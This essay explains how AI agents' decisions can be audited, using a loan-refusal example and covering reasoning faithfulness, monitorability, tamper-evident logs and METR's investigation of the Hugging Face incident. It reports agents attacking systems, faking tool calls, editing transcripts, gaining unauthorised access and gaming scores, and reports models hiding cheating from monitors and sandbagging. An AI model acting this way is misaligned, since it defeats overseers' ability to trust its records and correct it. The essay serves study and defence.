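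Investigators have found agents' written reasoning useful. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks'* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who led Redwood Research's investigation, said a lack of reasoning transcripts would have greatly undermined it. Investigators can use transcripts to find leads and check them against the recorded actions, even if some of the stated reasons are incomplete.

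Reading an agent's written reasoning closely is a poor way to tell whether it is faithful. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge the faithfulness of chains of thought from the open model Qwen3 on five data sets. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.44 and 0.67, where guessing scores 0.5. A detector that used Qwen3's internal activity averaged 0.75. It is still wrong too often to settle a dispute, and it requires access that customers of commercial models do not have.

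### How training changes the text

Rewarding correct answers has mixed effects on how faithful a model's reasoning is. When Chen and colleagues trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, its reasoning at first mentioned hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Basu and Chakraborty cite a 2026 study by Han and colleagues in which similar training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. The studies used different models and measures, so they may not contradict each other, but neither supports relying on rewards for correct answers to make reasoning faithful.

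The results were worse when the reward was faulty. Chen and colleagues rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings their reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. The reasoning often contained an invented argument for the wrong answer.

Developers could try to make an agent's written reasoning match how it decides by rewarding good reasoning and penalising bad reasoning, but this may change only what the agent writes. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever a monitor found plans to cheat in its reasoning. When the training pressure was strong, the model learned to cheat without writing down its intention, so its reasoning looked better but gave the researchers less information.

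Some developers use software to remove the chain of thought from each attempt, so the grader scores only the answer and the actions. This removes the direct incentive to write reasoning that looks good. Some indirect pressure may remain, because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, and habits it learns for one can spread to the other.

A lender trying to be accountable could easily make this mistake by fine-tuning its agent on reasoning that auditors had rated highly, which would teach the agent to write what auditors like. It would do better not to train the reasoning and to have the agent write a separate justification for readers.

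### GPT-6 Astra

Even reasoning that is not fully faithful can help people catch misbehaviour. Researchers call this property monitorability, meaning how well a reader of the reasoning can infer a particular fact about what the model did. OpenAI measures it by having a second model act as the monitor, and summarises the result with a score that combines two rates:

monitorability = share of real cases detected × share of innocent cases cleared

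A monitor that detects 90% of the runs in which a model cheated and clears 80% of the honest ones scores 0.72, while a monitor that flags every run scores 0.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, reports a substantial drop in scores when the monitor saw only the reasoning. Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. This was mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing, which left the monitor without evidence. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more. It remained in two tests because a change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning as if it had reached them independently of the change. In one of these tests, however, Astra's final answers cited the change more often than Sol's did, the reverse of the pattern Young found in open models.

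Those results come from ordinary conditions. Tests also found that Astra could underperform on purpose without detection and could sometimes get past monitors during sabotage tasks, but these more alarming findings come from tests that told it to evade monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says its findings are largely based on such tests. These tests show what Astra can do when instructed, but don't show that it evades monitors on its own. OpenAI also reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall.

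Astra has much more control over its reasoning text than earlier models do. OpenAI gave it instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When a model can shape this text more easily, an auditor has less reason to treat it as a by-product of the model's computation.

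Astra can also do more without writing out its reasoning. The system card cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggest that the length of task a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. This makes METR's argument weaker for newer models, because fewer tasks now require them to write out their reasoning.

The cause is disputed. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used a new technique that makes a model reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, identifies the technique as recurrent depth, in which a model runs information through some of its layers more than once before writing the next token. The model can then do more of its computation between tokens, where nobody can read it.

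OpenAI has not publicly described Astra's architecture. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting confused but did not deny that Astra uses recurrent depth, according to Gizmodo. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* quotes him as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the reasoning took place. The first statement leaves open whether the architecture helps Astra solve more problems without writing out its reasoning.

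OpenAI says it will limit further losses of monitorability unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it has not said what the limit is. Monitorability seems to have kept declining. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as reporting that the later GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does in some tests.

### Making the text carry the decision

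Asking a model to explain itself more carefully does little to make its answer depend on the steps it writes. Basu and Chakraborty told one model to say why each step was necessary and what would change without it. The model wrote more steps, but the share of steps whose removal changed the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

A developer has more influence over what information each step receives. Young cites a 2023 study by Radhakrishnan and colleagues in which splitting a question into smaller ones made the reasoning more faithful. Having a solver carry out the written steps goes further, because the answer then depends on those steps by construction.

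For the missed payment, the lender could use two model calls. The first reads the applicant's letter and fills in a few fields, such as the reason given, the date and whether the letter includes evidence. The second receives only those fields and the policy, and decides whether the explanation is reasonable. The applicant's name and address can affect the second call only if they influence how the first call fills in a field. The lender records these fields, so a loan officer can compare each one with the letter.

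The second call can still misjudge the fields, and its reasoning is still only a declared link, but the lender can easily test it by changing one field at a time and running it again. The arrangement also loses information. If an applicant writes that the bank has admitted the error by telephone and no field covers this, the second call won't receive that fact. Adding a free-text field for anything unusual would solve this, but it would also let some of the name, address and tone of the letter back in.

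## Keeping the record intact, complete and usable by outsiders

A lender's record of a decision helps settle a dispute only if nobody has changed it since. The lender usually keeps this record on its own computers, and may have to pay if the record reveals a mistake. An employee with access to an ordinary database could change the applicant's income from 3,000 to 3,400, or add an approval that no officer gave, and an outsider would not notice. Even an honest lender would have trouble proving that this had not happened.

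### Five ways a record can fail

Nian and colleagues work backwards from what an auditor has to deliver, which they write as a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under review, c is the context in which the agent took it, ν is whether it complied with the policy, r is who or what was responsible, and σ is whatever protects the evidence from alteration. Each part depends on a different property of the record, and the record of the loan refusal could lack any one of them:

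| Property | The auditor's question | A failure in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows that the agent fetched a credit report, but not what the report contained |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log shows that an officer approved the refusal, but not that another officer had rejected it ten minutes earlier |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent comply? | The log shows a ratio of 43%, but not the limit in force that day |
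| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log shows that a document-reading tool returned 3,000, but not which agent called it or which company supplied it |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | The log contains everything, but an administrator can edit it without leaving a sign |

Nian and colleagues also distinguish between whether a record exists and whether it is usable. A log that lists all 12 of an agent's tool calls covers every action, but if it keeps only six of the ten fields needed to reconstruct each call, its fidelity is 60%.

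The properties are not fully independent, because an auditor who cannot rule out tampering has little reason to trust the rest of the record. Nian and colleagues don't formally prove that five properties are sufficient, and they let whoever deploys the agent set the passing thresholds. A lender might decide that recording 95% of actions is enough, but the missing 5% could include every approval.

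Existing systems seem to neglect integrity more than any other property. None of the approaches Nian and colleagues compared covered all five properties, and only two protected their records against undetected changes. Wang and colleagues' survey also found few reports of tamper-evident traces. Neither group searched the whole field, and companies may have protections they don't publish.

### From an editable log to a signed one

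Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on four levels:

- *Level 0.* Anyone with access can change an entry without detection.
- *Level 1.* The log is append-only. People can add entries but not delete or reorder them, although no mathematical check ties the entries together.
- *Level 2.* A chain of hashes links the entries, so changing one of them breaks the links that follow.
- *Level 3.* Someone also signs the entries digitally, which lets an outsider verify them without relying on the system that produced them.

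A hash chain stores a link beside each entry. The software calculates the link from the entry and the previous link:

h(i) = H(entry i, h(i − 1))

H is the hash function, and a toy version of it shows how the chain works. Suppose H multiplies the previous link by 10, adds the new entry and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The chain starts from 0, and the log writes "decline" as 0:

| Entry | Original link | Link if the income were 3,400 |
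|---|---|---|
| Income: 3,000 | 90 | 5 |
| Debt payments: 1,290 | 56 | 79 |
| Ratio in per cent: 43 | 21 | 57 |
| Decision: 0 | 16 | 85 |

If an employee changes the income to 3,400 but not the links, an auditor who recalculates the first link gets 5 instead of the logged 90. If the employee changes that link too, the mismatch just moves to the next entry. The toy function is weak, since an income of 3,097 also produces 90. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

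The chain does not stop tampering by someone who can rewrite all of it. The lender could change the income, recalculate every link and store 5, 79, 57 and 85, and the new log would pass every internal check.

To prevent this, the lender has to store the latest link somewhere it can't change it, for example by sending it to an outside auditor every night or publishing it. If the auditor received 16 on the night of the refusal, a chain that later gives 85 at that point must have been altered. The auditor needs only the link, not the applicant's data. The lender could still rewrite entries made since it last sent or published a link, but most complaints arrive long after the link covering the decision has gone out.

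A digital signature does a similar job. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. But a lender that holds the secret key can alter the log and sign it again, so even a level 3 log protects the applicant from a dishonest lender only if an outsider holds the secret key or already has a copy of the signed entries.

Checking one entry in a long chain takes a lot of work because the auditor has to follow the links after it. In 2009, the computer scientists Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach arranged the hashes in a tree instead. Proving that an event belonged to a log of 80 million events might require 800 megabytes of data with a chain, but required only 3 kilobytes with their prototype. A lender could use such a tree to prove to an applicant that their entry was in the log without revealing anyone else's.

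None of this makes an entry true or the log complete. If the agent reads an income of 3,400 as 3,000, the chain preserves 3,000, and an event that the software never recorded leaves no broken link. The protection is still useful because, once a checkpoint covers the entry, the lender can no longer claim that the agent used the right income and refused the loan for some other reason.

### Adding approvals and waivers

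Even a perfect log of the refusal would not show why the lender had let this agent read bank statements. Ojewale and colleagues therefore propose an audit trail that starts with the choice of a model, or with the training data if an organisation trains its own, and continues through adaptation, testing, deployment and monitoring. The trail is chronological and tamper-evident. It records technical events alongside approvals, waivers and formal assurances, including their reasons and scope.

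The lender's trail might contain these entries:

| Date | Technical event | Governance decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | The team chose a version of a commercial model | The head of lending became its owner |
| 20 February | The agent misread 1% of incomes in a test on statements from 12 banks | The risk committee accepted this for loans under 10,000 |
| 24 February | Two of the banks changed the layout of their statements | The committee waived a new test until 30 April, to keep the launch date |
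| 1 March | The agent went live | The head of lending approved it for online applications |

If the agent refused the applicant in March after misreading a statement in one of the new layouts, an investigator could use the decision log to find the misread page and the trail to find the waiver of 24 February. The error would then look less like an accident and more like a risk that particular people accepted, and a reviewer could ask them why.

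In the bank scenario that Ojewale and colleagues describe, this information exists but is scattered across experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and emails. Their design gathers it in an append-only store. Small pieces of code in the existing development tools send an entry to the store whenever something relevant happens, and auditors search and verify the entries through a separate interface. They have published a Python library that does this. They also want prompts, search indexes, tool descriptions and safety policies to have version numbers. This matters for agents because a lender that rents a model will change these much more often than the model itself.

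Nian and colleagues object that this trail covers a model's lifecycle rather than an agent's run. It has events for the start of fine-tuning and the end of a deployment, but none for tool calls, retries or delegation. This is fair, but it seems more a reason to combine the two kinds of record than to choose between them. If the record of each refusal includes the version numbers of the model and its configuration, an investigator can trace the decision to the approvals behind it.

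An approval in the trail proves that an officer clicked a button, but the officer might have done so without opening the file. The lender could also record which documents the officer opened and for how long, although that would mean monitoring its staff more closely.

### Responsibility across several companies

According to Nian and colleagues, responsibility in real deployments often runs along a chain from the user to the agent, then to a skill (a packaged ability that the agent can load), a tool and an outside service. For example, the lender's agent might pass the bank statement to a document-reading tool from a software supplier. The tool converts the page to text and sends it to a model that a third company runs. If the lender's log shows only that the tool returned 3,000, several explanations remain:

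- The supplier's tool turned 3,400 into 3,000 before the model received the text.
- The model misread the correct text, perhaps because its provider had switched to a new version.
- The lender sent a poor scan, or used the tool on a type of statement the supplier had told it to avoid.
- A loan officer told the agent to skip the payslip that would have exposed the mistake.

Different companies hold the evidence for these explanations. If each company kept what it received and what it returned, an investigator could compare the two sides of every handover and find where the figure changed. To match the records, the companies would need a shared identifier for the application. Ojewale and colleagues propose shared identifiers and event formats because no single organisation controls the whole process.

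In practice, the links between companies are still weak. The Aegis policy gate records which component made a call and in which session, but not the full chain of delegation that led to it. Nian and colleagues also list an unsolved problem: how several parties, each holding part of a trace, could reach a joint verdict without any one of them receiving the complete record. Agents that load skills while they work make this harder, because the lender may not know beforehand whose code will run. At a minimum, the log should record each skill's version, signature and permissions.

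Finding the faulty component does not settle who is responsible for the error. Even if the trace shows that the supplier's tool caused it, the lender should correct the decision, because the applicant dealt only with the lender and the lender chose its suppliers. The lender may be able to recover its costs from the supplier.

### What a scan of six projects found

To see how ready today's agents are for this kind of scrutiny, Nian and colleagues used their own program to scan the code of six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The program reported 617 security problems and classified 269 as critical. About 64% involved tools that accept input from the language model without checking it.

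These are security findings, and Nian and colleagues do not present them as a measurement of auditability, but they argue that security and auditability are related. A log of tool calls is less trustworthy if an attacker can manipulate the tools, and an investigator cannot assign responsibility if agents do not have to prove their identity to each other.

The argument is reasonable, but we can infer little from the scan about a lender's agent. Only 134 of the findings were in the program's highest confidence tier. Some of the projects are research software not designed for regulated decisions, such as Generative Agents, which simulates the inhabitants of a small town. A project could also have secure tools but no useful log, or the reverse.

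### Recovering authorship when the log is missing

When people copy agents' output into reports, emails and ticketing systems, they often lose the record of who wrote what. Nian and colleagues' method, implicit execution tracing, hides this information in the text itself. As each agent writes, the software uses a secret key to shift the agent's word choices too slightly for a reader to notice. An auditor with the keys can then test which agent's pattern best fits each passage.

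With four to six agents working together, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. It also recovered most of the order of the agents' passages. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, correct attribution fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods under the same conditions.

The lower figures would not justify accusing anyone, because at least three attributions in four were wrong. If each agent had written an equal share of a text, random guessing would be right about 17% of the time with six agents and 25% with four. The other methods' very low scores suggest that the measure is stricter than this comparison implies.

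The method also has to be in place before the agents write anything, and it requires control over how the model selects words. A lender that rents a commercial model may not have that control. The method can't recover an approval that nobody logged or show whether an agent complied with a policy. The results also don't cover an attacker who deliberately tries to remove the pattern.

Nian and colleagues include missing logs in the Auditability Card, a short questionnaire for agent developers. Five of its questions cover the five properties, and the sixth covers what happens when logs are missing or detached from the output. They filled in part of the card for Aegis and answered that Aegis has no built-in recovery. A lender could ask suppliers to complete the card before it signs a contract, while it still has some influence over what they record.

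### The Hugging Face investigation

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave outsiders a rare chance to reconstruct what a large group of agents had done. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of its own research infrastructure during internal tests. OpenAI held nearly all of the records and invited outside researchers to study them.

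For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They relied mainly on two sets of records from OpenAI. One held 1.2 million entries, amounting to more than 70,000 messages and files, from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The other eventually held about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

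The investigators used the two sets to check whether the transcripts were complete. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could find the agent behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

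OpenAI then supplied a broader set of transcripts, which it chose with a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR drew another 100 messages. This time it found the exact action behind 93 of them and traced six more to an agent in the set. It concluded that the new transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

This kind of test would work for a lender too. An auditor could take 100 refusal letters from the system that sends the mail and look for each one in the agent's log. If some are missing, the log is incomplete, even if its hash chain is intact.

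With the fuller records, METR could establish that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how OpenAI's test would score them. METR could also trace information from the agent that posted it to the agents that read it, which required both sets of records.

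The times of individual actions were also uncertain, because the transcripts gave only rough start and end times. METR estimated the missing times from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock, and tested the method on about 139,000 known times. The median error was 12 seconds, but one estimate was about nine hours off. METR would not have needed to estimate if the software had recorded the time of each action.

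METR also found that agents had deliberately faked tool calls in over 7% of the transcripts. The fakes it found were small, obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out subtler cases. Many agents tried to edit their transcripts afterwards, apparently without success. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages on the board, but could not rule it out because OpenAI copied the board only after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it.

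Here the agents had an incentive to cheat, a better score, whereas discussions of tamper-evident logs usually assume that only the company has one. Checkpoints stored beyond the agents' reach would have revealed later edits to a log, but not a fake tool call, which was already false when the software recorded it. Detecting a fake call requires a second record that the agent cannot control, such as one from the server that should have received the call.

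### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions and a limited period. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and limited verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

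Readers criticised these terms in the comments on a LessWrong post of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI controlled what it could contain and could refuse access next time. METR acknowledges that it was conscious of possibly discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

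The criticism is reasonable, but comparing the messages with the transcripts shows that even limited access can be valuable. Without that comparison, the investigators might have mistaken 30% of the activity for most of it. OpenAI responded to the gap by providing more data, though it had no obligation to.

OpenAI published its own account on the same day. METR had not seen it in advance and did not check its claims. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. The action plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes more monitoring of its models' reasoning and a central process for responding to incidents.

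According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. A cheaper option for smaller companies might be to let an outsider choose which records to see.

### Storage and personal data

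The text of an agent's runs takes up fairly little storage. Suppose each loan application involves 200,000 tokens, or about 800 kilobytes of text. A lender with 100,000 applications a year would then store 80 gigabytes annually. Logging every model call in full takes more space, because an agent usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. With 40 calls per application, the total rises to about 1.6 terabytes. That still fits on a single hard drive, and storing repeated text only once would remove most of it. Copies of scanned documents would take more space.

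The contents of the log are a bigger concern. A bank statement can reveal someone's medical bills, religious donations and daily movements, and a detailed log copies all of it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that thorough records can conflict with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, which limits organisations to the personal data they need. They suggest recording selectively, hiding sensitive details and restricting access, but do not show which of these would leave enough evidence for an audit. Wang and colleagues also list privacy-aware auditing as an open challenge.

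For the loan refusal, the lender could keep the page that shows the income and leave out the list of purchases. This would protect the applicant's privacy, but the lender would have to guess what a future dispute will be about. If the agent had actually refused the loan because of a payment to a gambling site, the record would not contain the evidence.

### Deleting data without breaking the chain

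The AI Act requires logs from the systems it covers to be kept for at least six months, but the GDPR requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. The GDPR makes an exception for data needed in legal claims, so a lender can usually justify keeping the record of a refusal for as long as the applicant could still sue.

Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the links, so the lender can keep the personal data in a separate store and put only its hash in the chain. When deletion is due, the lender can delete the data and leave the chain intact.

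A plain hash does not hide a simple value such as an income. If the income is a whole number up to 10,000, anyone who has the hash can try every possibility in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. The software should combine the income with a long random number before it calculates the hash, and store that number with the data. Once the lender has deleted both the number and the data, nobody can work out the income from the hash. Auditors can no longer check the income either, so the lender should not delete anything while a complaint is open.

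### Trade secrets and reading time

A company may have good reasons to keep parts of a log from outsiders. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it held back details of how it had trained and used its research model. A lender might worry that its prompts would help fraudsters write convincing applications. The lender could show the full log only to an auditor bound by confidentiality. Checkpoints would still protect the applicant, because the auditor could use them to confirm that the lender has not altered the log since the refusal.

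The scarcest resource is probably the time of people who can read the logs. METR says many of its transcripts are millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain almost a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read full time.

METR therefore handed most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them. Using a model from a different developer would reduce that risk, although its work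 would still need checking.

If a program checks the agent's labelled fields in every case, a lender's auditors should only need to read a sample. If 1% of refusals contained an error, a random sample of 300 refusals would have about a 95% chance of including at least one with an error. The auditors have to draw the sample themselves, because the lender might leave out refusals it doesn't want examined.
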